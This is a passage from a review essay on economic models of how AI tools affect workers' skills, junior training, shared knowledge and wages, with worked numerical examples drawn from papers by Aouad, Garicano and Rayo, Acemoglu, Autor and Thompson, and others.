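*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) assumes from the start that workers are short-sighted, though it reports that its main results also hold for workers who look ahead. Workers choose how much effort to make, and output depends on their effort, their skill and the AI. They add effort until more isn't worth the trouble, and they reach that point sooner with better AI. If skill is fixed and the tool always works, output never falls as the tool improves, even though workers make less effort.

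A better tool can lower average output when skill depends on effort. In this version of the model, workers move up a skill level more often when they try harder, and drop back at a constant rate. In an invented example with two levels, unskilled workers make just enough effort to produce 20 units, and skilled workers produce 21 with no effort. Half the workforce is skilled at any time, so average output is 20.5. With a better tool, skilled workers produce 22, but unskilled workers can produce 20 without trying. Few of them then move up, so only one worker in 21 is skilled and average output falls to 20.1. Workers at each skill level produce at least as much as before, but more of them are unskilled. Aouad and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

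If the tool improves further, output rises again, because workers have already stopped making any effort and have no more to lose. Output goes up, down and up again as AI gets better. At least with two skill levels, the dip occurs only if skill development is sensitive enough to AI, relative to how sensitive output is, and skills decay fast enough. Almost everyone ends up at the top level of a foundational skill anyway, because people hardly forget it. Aouad and colleagues expect the dip in advanced or newly learned skills, such as using an unfamiliar programming library.

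The second paradox involves no skill loss. Suppose a finished task is worth 1, doing it by hand takes effort that the worker counts as a loss of 0.3, and an AI does the whole task 80% of the time and nothing otherwise. The worker has to decide how hard to work before knowing whether the AI will succeed. Effort helps only in the 20% of cases where the AI fails, so it adds 0.2 on average, which is less than the 0.3 loss. The worker therefore makes no effort, and average output is 0.8, compared with 1 without AI. If the AI worked only 60% of the time, effort would add 0.4, so the worker would do the task properly and output would be 1, higher than with the more reliable AI.

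The worker is better off with 0.8 for no effort than with 1 minus 0.3 for the effort of finishing the task, so the loss falls on whoever needed the task done. An improvement in the AI may lower output if the returns to extra input diminish faster and faster, as in the example, where anything beyond a finished task is worthless, but not if they diminish more and more slowly. It also can't lower output if workers can check what the AI has produced before they decide how hard to work.

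Checking the AI's work takes skill, however, and this can also widen the gap between experts and novices. Experts can tell when the AI has failed, and stepping in keeps them in practice. Novices can't tell, so they may trust the AI throughout and learn nothing. Under certain conditions, workers cluster at high and low skill levels, with few in between. This prediction is milder than Caosun and Aral's permanent split, because individuals still move between the levels. The explanation also seems more convincing, since it assumes only that people who know a subject are better at spotting mistakes in it.

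### Machines that fail, and workers who can leave

In Caosun and Aral's model, the AI never breaks down. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) focus on breakdowns in *Managing the Human Fallback*. They distinguish an AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). All the workers in their model are worse than the AI when it works. A firm that keeps them engaged, by having them do or check part of the work, therefore gives up some output now so that they can take over more effectively when the AI fails.

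How much engagement does it take to keep a worker's skill from falling? Writing $f$ for the rate of forgetting, $\ell$ for the rate of learning and $\pi$ for the chance that the AI fails, the answer is

$$h = \frac{f}{f + \ell\pi}.$$

With illustrative values of $f = 0.3$ and $\ell = 0.5$, a worker has to be engaged in 57% of the workflow to keep the skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. Workers need the skill when the AI fails, but those failures also give them practice. A more reliable AI therefore makes the skill less necessary, while requiring more engagement to keep it.

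A firm whose workers can't leave keeps its least skilled workers the most engaged in the work, because they learn the most from each hour of engagement and their wages rise least as they learn. The firm wants a fallback that is good enough, so it lets workers above that level lose some of their skill. It reduces engagement if it expects the AI to become more reliable. Expecting the AI to become more capable but no more reliable doesn't change the level of engagement it chooses, because human skill matters only when the AI is down.

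Mobility can reverse this. Singh and colleagues suppose that two firms pay the same market wage for the same skill, so they can compete for workers only by offering jobs that teach more. More skill is worth most to workers who are already highly skilled, and who also cost the least to engage because they are nearly as good as the AI. Firms may then engage the most skilled workers in the model, those just below the AI's level, and neglect the rest. If workers care little about what a job teaches them, mobility instead lowers engagement below what a single firm would choose, because workers can leave with skill the firm has paid for.

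With mobility, a more capable AI raises engagement, while a more reliable one can raise or lower it. In one numerical example, engagement peaks when the AI fails about half the time. That peak depends on assuming that workers learn both from watching the AI succeed and from covering for its failures. When Singh and colleagues let workers learn from only one of the two, the peak weakened or disappeared.

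Novices do well in the single-firm version and badly in Caosun and Aral's low-$\beta$ example because only the first firm needs people who can take over when the AI breaks down, which gives it a reason to train its weakest workers. In the low-$\beta$ example, the AI never breaks down and the firm wants only this year's output, so it has no reason to train them.

### A tool that rewards good judgement

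Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, are the most optimistic. The title comes from Steve Jobs's description of computers. In their model, a person works on something in rounds, such as a product design. In each round they may spot a possible improvement, with probability $g$, and then put effort into carrying it out. If the net benefit of each improvement is $M$, the whole process is worth

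$$V = \frac{gM}{1-g}.$$

A tool such as design software lowers the effort people put into execution and raises $M$. This makes skill at execution matter less and the ability to spot improvements matter more. Someone who spots an improvement half the time makes one improvement on average, and someone who spots one 80% of the time makes four, so a tool that adds 10 to the value of each improvement is worth 10 to the first person and 40 to the second.

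Agrawal and colleagues use this to explain why AI might first narrow the gaps between workers and later widen them. The tool helps people with weak execution skills most, which narrows the gaps at first. As the tool gets better, differences in people's ability to spot improvements outweigh this effect. They also consider a second kind of judgement, knowing what to do with a result. A doctor who can't identify a treatment gains little from a more accurate diagnosis. A tool usually makes this judgement more valuable too, but may not if people cut their effort so much in response that they succeed less often.

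The model treats all these abilities as fixed, which is a large omission. In it, nobody gets worse at execution through lack of practice, and nobody's eye for improvements depends on having done the work by hand. Suppose instead that a designer who stops drawing gradually becomes less observant, and $g$ falls from 0.8 to 0.75. The average number of improvements drops from four to three, and the tool has to raise $M$ by a third to compensate. People who worry about dull work disappearing believe something like this happens, and Agrawal and colleagues neither support nor refute this belief. Their result shows which skill to protect, but not whether people can protect it without practising the other one.

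### If AI keeps improving

Caosun and Aral hold $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed. In the worked case, output takes about seven years to fall below its old level, and the AI seems very unlikely to stay the same for that long. Singh and colleagues cite Google's figures that AI generated about half of its new code in late 2025 and about three-quarters in 2026.

Suppose $\alpha$ rises from 1 to 1.5 within those seven years. Long-run output is then 1.05, so the permanent loss never happens. The reason for adopting the AI still holds, because with $\beta = 1$ the value of a unit of skill doesn't depend on what the AI can do, and the rule for the best level of use doesn't change. But the worker loses more skill, and output would drop further if the AI disappeared. Usage triples to 37.5% and skill settles at 0.625, so output without the AI would fall to 0.625, compared with 0.875 for a worker who had used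 the weaker AI. Practice would restore the skill, but recovering half of the loss would take about 2.3 years.

In Aouad and colleagues' model, output also recovers from its dip once the tool is good enough. A workforce might pass through the dip quickly, or a mediocre tool might keep it there for years. Caosun and Aral point out that $\beta$ may also gradually fall while the technology stays the same, because people who check the AI's work carefully at first tend to become more passive as they get used to it. That could turn a lasting gain into a lasting loss.

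*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) treats machine capability as a changing variable that can either raise or lower human reasoning and knowledge. Depending on the values chosen for the model, human ability may settle at a stable level, lose that stable level altogether, or rise and fall in cycles. We therefore can't tell from the mathematics alone which outcome to expect, and Jolakoski and colleagues describe irreversible decline as an open empirical question.

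### If forgetting is slower than learning

Caosun and Aral use one rate for learning and forgetting, and state that their qualitative results hold with two. The general pattern does hold, but the answer for a particular tool can change completely. In the worked case with $\alpha = 1$, if forgetting is a third as fast as learning, the decision-maker uses AI for about 31% of the work instead of 12.5%. Skill settles at 0.87, almost the same as with equal rates, but output settles at about 1.08, so there is no longer a long-run loss. If forgetting is twice as fast as learning, the threshold for using AI at all rises from 0.75 to 1.5, and the decision-maker doesn't use it.

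So there is still a range of tools that raise output at first and lower it later, but nobody can tell whether a given tool falls in that range without measuring how fast the skill fades. Caosun and Aral have no such measurements and no direct measure of $\alpha$, and they did not test their predictions about skill over time. They did use a US database of occupations to build a rough proxy for $\beta$, which correctly separated three studies in which AI helped weaker workers most from two in which it helped stronger workers most.

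### If people learn from using AI

The models differ most on how using AI affects skill. Caosun and Aral assume that it always causes a net loss of skill, and their more general proof, which allows for other output functions and learning rules, depends on the same assumption. In Singh and colleagues' model, workers can learn from AI-assisted work as long as the firm keeps them involved.

A small gain in another skill could cancel the long-run loss of output, which in the worked case is only 1.6% of what the worker produced before. A programmer who loses some fluency in a language could make up the loss by getting slightly better at system design, or at judging what the AI has written. The early benefits of adoption would remain, so AI would then be a clear improvement by the model's own measure. But the programmer would still be worse at writing code unaided, and skill in system design is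 no substitute for that when the AI is unavailable. The old skill declines unless AI teaches it, as a good tutor might.

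## Models in which other people bear the cost

The models of individual workers mostly leave out $E$, the cost of a lost skill to other people. Even in the Augmentation Trap, the loss affects only a worker and a manager. Other economists have modelled losses to young people who never find anyone to train them, and to strangers who would have used knowledge that nobody produces any more. In these models, people's choices can be harmful overall even when each person chooses sensibly.

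### How juniors pay for training

In Becker's model, trainees pay for general training by accepting a lower wage, which works only while their work is worth more than the training costs. Suppose a machine takes over most of a trainee's work, and the work that remains is worth only 5,000 a year. If the training costs 10,000, the wage that covers it is minus 5,000. The trainee would have to pay the firm and also find money for living expenses. Borrowing is difficult because a bank can't repossess a skill.

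In *The AI Becker problem*, a Silicon Continent essay, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills a first-year associate's contract review at 400 to 600 dollars an hour. That revenue covers the associate's salary and keeps them at the firm long enough to learn the trade. AI tools can now review the documents in minutes. Garicano worries that a junior will produce nothing worth billing, whereas the firms in Becker's model worried that rivals would hire the people they had trained.

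Firms sometimes pay for general training. In the late 1990s, Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke dropped Becker's assumption that rivals bid wages up to the full value of the work. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) summarises this line of research as showing that a firm can recover its costs if few employers compete for the worker, or if rivals can't tell how much training the worker has had. The firm's margin grows when training raises output by more than it raises the wage. If a worker's annual output goes from 50,000 to 65,000 and the wage from 45,000 to 52,000, the margin rises by 8,000 a year, from 5,000 to 13,000, so training that costs 20,000 pays for itself in two and a half years, ignoring interest.

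This reason to train juniors doesn't depend on their doing routine work, so AI won't necessarily remove it. But the junior has to stay long enough, and the firm has to pay them while they produce very little.

### Why an expert teaches slowly

Garicano and Rayo's model keeps Becker's assumption of a competitive market. An expert teaches a novice who has no money and can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. Teaching is instant and free, so the expert could teach everything on the first day, but the novice would then leave without paying. The expert therefore teaches a little at a time, and the novice works unpaid to learn the rest.

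The length of the training follows from a short calculation. Suppose it lasts $T$ years, and a fully trained novice produces $H$ a year from then on and keeps it. At an interest rate of $r$, that income is worth $H/r$. A novice who leaves early, when they can produce $y$ a year, has a career worth $y/r$. Staying is worth $H/r$, but only from the end of training, so after $t$ years it is worth $e^{-r(T-t)}H/r$. The most the expert can safely have taught by then is whatever makes the two equal:

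$$y(t) = He^{-r(T-t)}.$$

The novice's output grows at rate $r$, and the expert takes all of it. Discounted to the start, each year of training brings in the same amount, $He^{-rT}$, so the total is

$$HTe^{-rT}.$$

Longer training gives the expert more years of free work, but the novice has to start with less knowledge, or there won't be enough left to teach to keep them from leaving. The expert's total gain is highest at $T = 1/r$, where the novice starts out producing $H/e$, about 37% of full output. Garicano and Rayo (2017) call this the "1/e rule". The expert gives away that first portion of knowledge, and the novice earns the rest with labour.

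With an interest rate of 10% and a final output of 100,000 a year, training lasts ten years. The expert collects about 368,000 in present value, and the novice's career is worth the same at the start. Teaching everything at once would have produced 1 million, so slow teaching wastes about 264,000. More is wasted when novices can choose how hard to work. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019) finds that apprentices compensate the expert partly by working harder than is efficient.

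### The expertise leverage ratio

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add an AI that does the routine work juniors exchange for training. Their result depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. They prove that if this ratio is above $e$, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI.

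The $e$ comes from the calculation above. Let $L$ be the output of the novice who only just outperforms AI, so the ratio is $R = H/L$, and suppose anyone who knows less is worth nothing to the expert. The expert wants to start the novice at $H/e$. If $R$ is above $e$, then $H/e$ is above $L$, and AI replaces only work that the novice would have skipped anyway because of the free first lesson. Training still lasts $1/r$ years. The expert earns $H/(re)$, which is less than before only if AI has lowered $H$.

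If $R$ is below $e$, a novice who starts at $H/e$ is useless, so the expert has to give away enough knowledge to bring the novice up to $L$, which leaves less to sell. Training shrinks to $\ln(R)/r$ years and brings in $L\ln(R)/r$. The table shows one ratio on each side of the threshold, with an interest rate of 10%.

| | Before AI | Ratio of 3.75 | Ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate's yearly output | 100,000 | 150,000 | 120,000 |
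| Yearly output of a novice who just outperforms AI | – | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Novice's output at the start of training | 36,800 | 55,200 | 80,000 |
| Length of training | 10 years | 10 years | 4.1 years |
| Expert's total earnings from training | 368,000 | 552,000 | 324,000 |

With a ratio of 1.5, the graduate produces 20% more than before AI, but the expert earns 12% less from training that graduate. If AI improves until a barely useful novice produces 110,000 and a graduate still produces 120,000, training lasts about ten months and brings in 96,000. A firm that spends more than 96,000 on recruiting and supervising each junior will stop hiring juniors.

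Training hasn't necessarily become less profitable if the ratio is below $e$. If AI raised the graduate's output to 240,000 and the barely useful novice's to 120,000, the ratio would be only 2, but the expert would earn about 832,000. Juniors who get a place also gain from shorter training. With the ratio of 1.5, their careers are worth 800,000 at the start, more than twice as much as before. The losers are the people no firm will train and, later, the clients who would have needed them.

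Garicano and Rayo have changed the definition of the ratio. An earlier version of *Training in the Age of AI* compared the graduate's output with that of AI alone, as does *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), a Kellogg Insight article based on an interview with Rayo. The two definitions can give different answers if AI also helps the novice. Suppose a graduate produces 150,000, AI alone produces 50,000, and a novice who just outperforms AI produces 60,000. The old ratio is 3, which is safe. The new one compares the graduate with that novice and is 2.5, which is too low to be safe.

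The calculation also assumes that a novice's whole output counts once it exceeds AI's. If the expert could get AI's output without the novice, and valued only what the novice added to it, training would last ten years regardless of AI's ability. The expert's earnings would then depend on the difference between the graduate's output and AI's instead of the ratio. If a graduate produced 120,000 and AI produced 80,000, the expert would earn only 147,000.

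Rayo suggests to Kellogg Insight that universities could train students until they add more than AI does alone. This would save firms the cost of the first lesson, which is zero in the model but not in a real office. However, a student who arrives well above that point has less training left to buy, so the firm has less to gain from hiring them. *The AI Becker problem* mentions a more direct subsidy, Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs to firms that provide certified training. Training could also get much cheaper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a shift from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice", in which juniors train on realistic AI-generated simulations, though they would still need the money to pay for them.

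Employers seem to expect to train fewer people. In *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, Gschwendt and Schilter described hypothetical automation to recruiters at over 2,800 Swiss firms. The more tasks the recruiters expected to automate, and the sooner they expected it, the more training places they planned to cut. The cases were imagined, but they varied at random, so automation is the likely reason for the planned cuts.

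Experts may also hold back because the novice could replace them. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (Kuang, Liu and Wei, 2025) models a firm that pays senior workers to train their own competitors. When careers end in retirement, seniors teach everything they know by the time they leave, since a rival can't hurt them after that. The firm keeps its promise to pay because bringing an untrained successor up to standard would be expensive, and the greater that expense, the faster seniors teach. By the same logic, AI that could make up for a successor's lack of training would slow the teaching.

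### Learning from a worse expert

Counting junior jobs can miss part of the damage. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which people spend the first half of their lives as novices and the second half as experts. Each novice works for one expert, picks up that expert's tacit knowledge, and becomes exactly as skilled. Each expert needs several novices, so there are only enough novices for the best experts to operate. Every generation therefore learns from the best experts of the one before, which makes the economy grow.

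Suppose machines take over some of the novices' tasks. The best experts need fewer novices, and the ones they no longer hire go to weaker experts who previously couldn't make a profit. No novice loses a job. Output rises immediately, because the machines do those tasks better and more experts are producing. But some novices now learn from weaker experts, so they pass on less when they become experts themselves.

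The size of the effect depends on how many novices each expert takes on and how much better the best experts are than the rest. Suppose skills follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few people far outperform everybody else, with an exponent of 4. If each expert who operates has $n$ novices, skills grow by a factor of $n^{1/4}$ per generation, which is 41% with four novices and 32% with three. Going from four to three lets a third of experts operate instead of a quarter. If output is proportional to the expert's skill, this immediately raises output by 24%, not counting the machines' own productivity. The gain then shrinks and is gone by the third generation after adoption. From the fourth generation on, output is lower than it would have been without the machine.

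If a generation lasts 30 years, that loss begins more than a century after the decision. Whether the change is harmful overall depends on how much weight we give later generations. With these invented numbers, total discounted output falls only if the discount rate is below about 2% a year. The example unrealistically assumes that the technology stays the same for that long, but it shows why no firm would notice the problem.

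The best experts would keep their novices if the novices could pay them enough. Novices already accept low wages to work with these experts, and in Ide's model the wages reach zero. A novice with savings or a loan could pay for the position, but the novices in the model have neither, and the machine has made the labour they can offer less valuable. Automating is a sound decision for the expert, who ignores the income that the displaced novice and the novice's future trainees would have earned.

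Automation can also speed up growth. If it reduces the time an expert spends supervising each project, the expert can run more projects and may end up with more novices overall. New tasks that require people have the same effect. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but says there is little direct evidence on where the displaced juniors go. There are only anecdotal reports of graduates taking jobs at mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them.

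Ide assumes that novices learn everything from one mentor, which makes the choice of mentor matter as much as possible. People who also learn from colleagues, books or AI would lose less by working for a weaker expert.

### Knowledge as a by-product

A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working system as a reward. Posting the explanation on a public question-and-answer site such as Stack Overflow may help many others but brings the engineer almost nothing. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use this example of an externality in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, which models what happens when AI removes the engineer's reason to work the problem out.

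As an invented example, suppose 1,000 engineers could each gain 100 dollars a year by asking a chatbot instead of working problems out and posting the answers. Each engineer who stops posting costs every other engineer 20 cents a year, or about 200 dollars in total. If everybody switches, each ends up about 100 dollars a year worse off, but anyone who then went back alone would lose another 100.

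Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. A good decision takes both, and they assume knowing the context is worthless without general knowledge. When people work on their own case, they learn about it and also add slightly to the general knowledge everyone shares. In the basic model, AI gives advice only about the individual case.

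General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so people have to keep renewing it. If $X_t$ is its precision in period $t$ (the inverse of the variance of people's best estimate), then

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda I e_t} + \Sigma^2.$$

Here $e_t$ is the effort each person makes, $\lambda$ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, $I$ is the number of people who pool what they learn, and $\Sigma^2$ is how much the world changes each period. Suppose the stock is 4, people add 1 per period, and $\Sigma^2$ is 0.05. Then $1/5 + 0.05 = 1/4$, so the stock stays at 4. If people add half as much because AI helps them with their own cases, the stock declines to about 2.9.

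Effort may then fall further, because studying one's own case is less useful when general knowledge is poor. Whether knowledge falls to zero depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1%. The critical value is 4. When the stock of knowledge is very small, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter and the reward for effort to about 71%. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls to half, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, and knowledge disappears.

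If the elasticity is above 4, the outcome depends on whether AI's accuracy exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, society can keep a high level of general knowledge if it starts with enough, but the amount it needs to start with rises as AI gets more accurate. Above the threshold, general knowledge falls to zero from any starting point, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. The AI's advice about each case remains accurate, but nobody has enough general knowledge to benefit from it. If the elasticity is below 4, no finite level of accuracy causes collapse, though more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge.

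In both cases, under a mild technical condition, the advice has a best level of accuracy, and going beyond it leaves people worse off in the long run. Making good advice slightly better helps little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm the less of it remains.

Better pooling of what people learn always helps in the basic model. If more people share their findings, the same effort produces more general knowledge, which makes everyone's effort more rewarding, so they put in more. Pooling also raises the accuracy threshold, the highest AI accuracy that society can tolerate, but slowly. In large communities, each tenfold increase in the number of people who share raises it by roughly the same amount.

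### Would people really stop learning?

An elasticity above 4 means that halving the reward for effort cuts effort by more than 94%. Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure whether anyone responds this extremely. They expect effort to be less elastic in fields such as medicine, where professional standards require years of training. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) list the lack of measurement among their main objections. They argue that liability, licences and reputation keep doctors, lawyers and engineers learning, so collapse is more likely in fields where nobody checks how much effort people make.

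As one piece of evidence that people contribute less, they report that the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But programmers may be reasoning just as much in private chats and company wikis, and the people who stopped posting may have put the time into harder problems whose solutions they share. To find out, Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams that get AI at different times and counting what they contribute publicly. That would measure only the short-run response, while the collapse depends on how people respond in the long run.

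They also propose testing whether AI's advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. This is a good question about real AI systems, but a poor test of Acemoglu and colleagues' equations, which keep the AI's accuracy fixed. In those equations, the advice loses value only because people can't use it.

Kallel and El Louadi also raise more general doubts. They point out that most fears for human thought since Socrates complained about writing have proved wrong, though they accept that AI differs from earlier tools because it can do the reasoning itself. They also object that using fixed categories of knowledge captures the abilities people lose but misses new ones, such as judging a machine's output.

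### Other sources of general knowledge

The basic model's weakest assumption is that AI produces no general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. AI can also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so the same effort produces more general knowledge. In mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, AI plainly adds to general knowledge.

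Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this themselves. In one extension, AI generates "synthetic data" that add a fixed amount to general knowledge in every period. The stock of knowledge then can't fall to zero, although it still falls as AI's advice gets more accurate. In the numerical example, even if people stop contributing altogether and machines add only 0.25 per period, a quarter of what people used to add, the stock settles at about 2.1, more than half of its old level.

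But the extension holds the machine's contribution fixed as its advice improves, when the same progress would probably raise both. In Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version, general knowledge can increase with AI's accuracy if the machine's contribution grows fast enough. Similarly, in another extension by Acemoglu and colleagues, where better AI also improves pooling, their warning holds only if pooling improves slowly enough relative to the elasticity of effort.

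Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike and lives for a single period. In reality, generations overlap, and older experts pass on knowledge because they care about their successors or their reputations, so they still have a reason to do it when AI helps with individual cases. Robbins compares these experts to grandmothers, whom some anthropologists credit with making long childhoods possible. Even a few such people would keep general knowledge above zero, in the same way as the synthetic data.

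This is a fair criticism of the single-period assumption, but older experts, unlike synthetic data, were once novices. If today's juniors never get trained, or learn from weaker experts, fewer people in forty years will be able to fill the grandmother's role. Robbins's floor under general knowledge would then last about one working life, unless the problems in Garicano and Rayo's and Ide's models have been solved by then.

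### Limiting the AI or paying the learner

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator limit AI's accuracy by adding random noise to its personal advice. If general knowledge has already fallen too far, the regulator first blocks the advice completely, so that people have to work things out themselves and rebuild that knowledge, and then allows advice up to the best level of accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues judge a policy by average welfare over an infinite future, so their measure ignores any harm during a temporary ban, however long it lasts, even though patients could get worse diagnoses in that time.

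Kallel and El Louadi think a general limit is politically infeasible, since no developer wants to make its product worse and no leading country wants to cap its own lead. They think rules for particular professions are more realistic. They prefer to strengthen the institutions that collect and check human knowledge, such as universities and open repositories, something a country can do alone. Robbins would create senior posts for people who check and correct what AI produces.

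Loans could help the novices in Garicano and Rayo's model and in Ide's, because they gain from training but can't pay for it. Rayo mentions that trainees could agree to work for lower pay for some years after training. This has the same effect as a loan if courts will enforce it. A loan wouldn't get the engineer's explanation posted, because the people who would benefit are strangers who don't yet know they will need it, and some of them haven't started work. Kallel and El Louadi suggest rewarding the engineer instead, for example with free access to AI in exchange for corrections and data.

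## Wages and jobs after skills were automated

Computers took over routine office work decades before chatbots, so economists can check what happened to the workers. In 1980, accounting clerks in the United States recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, compiled inventories and worked out prices. Both jobs involved many procedures that a programmer could write down, and they paid roughly the same. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared the two jobs in 1980 and 2018 and found that they had changed in opposite directions.

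| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: number employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks: hourly wage after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks: number employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks: hourly wage after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Inventory clerks started out earning 9% more than accounting clerks and ended up earning 32% less. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) explain that computers took over the easier part of accounting clerks' work and the harder part of inventory clerks' work. Accounting clerks who no longer did basic bookkeeping spent more time on problems that take training to solve. Inventory clerks who no longer compiled inventories or computed prices were left with counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone can do.

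### How losing a task changes who can do a job

In Autor and Thompson's model, workers' expertise runs from 0 to 1, and so does the difficulty of expert tasks. People can do any task up to their own level and none above it. Each occupation has a hardest task, at level $\phi$, and everyone in the occupation must do all the tasks that machines can't. Every occupation also includes some generic tasks, such as greeting customers, which need no training and which machines never take over. If machines can do every expert task up to level $I$, a worker with expertise $e$ can enter the occupation when

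$$\max(e, I) \ge \phi.$$

If an occupation's hardest task is at 0.6 and machines reach only 0.4, the machines do some of the work, but the rest still requires someone with expertise of at least 0.6. Each worker produces more and nobody new qualifies, so pay rises. Once machines reach 0.6, only the generic tasks remain. Anyone can then do the job, so employment jumps and pay drops to the level of other jobs that anyone can do. Workers in occupations above 0.6 gain from the same improvement in the machines. In this model, such improvements always raise total output but always leave someone worse off.

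The model assumes that customers buy a lot more of a service when it gets cheaper. If they don't, the number of accounting clerks might have fallen because businesses need only so much bookkeeping. Autor and Thompson accept this explanation as plausible, though their own is that fewer people were qualified.

They also assume that once a machine can do a task, nobody in the economy needs the expertise for it. In the cost comparison, this amounts to setting $p$ and $V$ to zero, which means that no emergency requires the skill and no other skills depend on it. The assumption is reasonable for a model of wages, because employers seldom pay for a skill they don't expect to use. But it means we can't infer from a fall in pay whether the skill was safe to lose.

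### Measuring expertise by rare words

To test the model, Autor and Thompson needed to know how much expertise each of thousands of tasks requires. They estimated this from the vocabulary of official job descriptions. Economists say "elasticity" to each other because it is quicker than explaining the idea, but they use ordinary words with strangers. A job description written for the general public should therefore contain a specialist word only where plain words would take too long.

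A word counts as expert if it is rare and mostly appears in one subject. "Elasticity" qualifies, but "pernicious" is less expert than its rarity suggests, because it appears in writing about law, medicine, literature and much else. The score starts from a standard index of word frequency,

$$\text{SFI} = 10\,(\log_{10} U + 4),$$

where $U$ is how often the word occurs per million words, adjusted for how widely it is spread across subjects. Autor and Thompson subtract this from 100, so that "color" scores 39 and "luminance", which is about a thousand times rarer, scores 69.5. A task's expertise is the average over its words, and an occupation's expertise is the average over its tasks.

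The method wrongly rates mopping as expert work because "mop" is a rare word in print. Autor and Thompson partly correct for this with a list of 3,000 words that ten-year-olds know. The method also underrates some expert work, such as physicists devising "procedures for physical testing of materials", because all of those words are common. Higher measured expertise goes with higher pay in eleven of the twelve broad groups of occupations, but with lower pay among managerial occupations, because their job descriptions are so vague ("prepare plans"). Across all 303 occupations, one standard deviation more measured expertise went with about 18% higher wages in 1980 and 36% higher in 2018, so the measure does seem to capture something that employers pay for.

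Autor and Thompson next identified which tasks had been added or removed between 1977 and 2018, using the US government's detailed descriptions of occupations from those two years. The descriptions came from different databases and were worded differently, so Autor and Thompson used a language model to turn each task description into a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close neighbour in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close neighbour in 1977.

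File clerks, for example, stopped punching data onto cards and started typing it into computers. The tasks they lost required less expertise than the job's average, so losing them raised that average by 0.23 standard deviations. The data entry they gained required even less expertise and lowered the average by 0.28. Proofreaders no longer had to place the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board, so their remaining work required more expertise on average. Dispatchers stopped rerouting telegraph and submarine cable circuits, and their job came to require less expertise.

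### What happened to pay and employment

Autor and Thompson found that an occupation whose expertise rose by 0.1 standard deviations had about 1.8% higher wages and 5% lower employment than it would otherwise have had. These estimates compare occupations within the same broad group and hold the number of tasks constant. When the number of tasks grew by 10%, wages rose by about 3% and employment by about 14%. The effect of automation therefore depends on which tasks a machine takes over as well as how many. Many forecasts of job losses have counted the tasks a machine can do without considering which ones they are.

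These are averages, and occupations vary widely around them. The change in expertise accounts for only about 4% of the differences in wage growth left after allowing for the other factors, so it would be a poor guide to any single occupation's future.

Changes in an occupation's wages might also have caused its tasks to change. To address this, Autor and Thompson ran a second test based only on each occupation's tasks in 1977. Two-thirds of the tasks that later disappeared were routine, compared with a sixth of the new ones, so they calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if all its routine tasks vanished. Relative wages later rose in occupations that stood to gain expertise and fell by a similar amount in those that stood to lose it.

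The results for employment are weaker. The same calculation predicted employment only after Autor and Thompson left out four occupations in which employment had collapsed, including telephone operators and lathe operators. They have a reason for leaving these out, since their model assumes that every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do. But this means the model doesn't cover occupations that nearly vanish, which are an important part of what people want to know about automation.

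A higher average wage also doesn't mean any particular clerk got a raise. The average rises if the worst-paid clerks leave, even if everyone else's pay stays the same. Autor and Thompson's analysis suggests that both the mix of workers and the pay for the same worker changed, but they could not separate the two with any confidence.

### People already in the job and people who come later

Satellite navigation can hurt experienced taxi drivers while helping people outside the job. A driver who has memorised a city's streets has valuable knowledge that most motorists lack. Satellite navigation gives every motorist a usable route, so more people can drive a taxi, and the experienced driver's knowledge earns less than it did. That driver still knows the streets, so the knowledge is obsolete rather than forgotten, but new drivers never learn them.

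Suppose a city has 1,000 taxi drivers who earn 30 dollars an hour. Navigation software lets another 500 people, who were earning 18 dollars elsewhere, start driving, and earnings fall to 25 dollars. Each experienced driver loses 5 dollars an hour and each new one gains 7. If fares fall by as much as pay, the 5,000 dollars an hour that the experienced drivers lose goes to their passengers. The new drivers gain 3,500 dollars an hour in total, and passengers also benefit from the extra trips. The city as a whole is better off, but most of the passengers' savings come from the earnings of drivers who spent years learning the streets.

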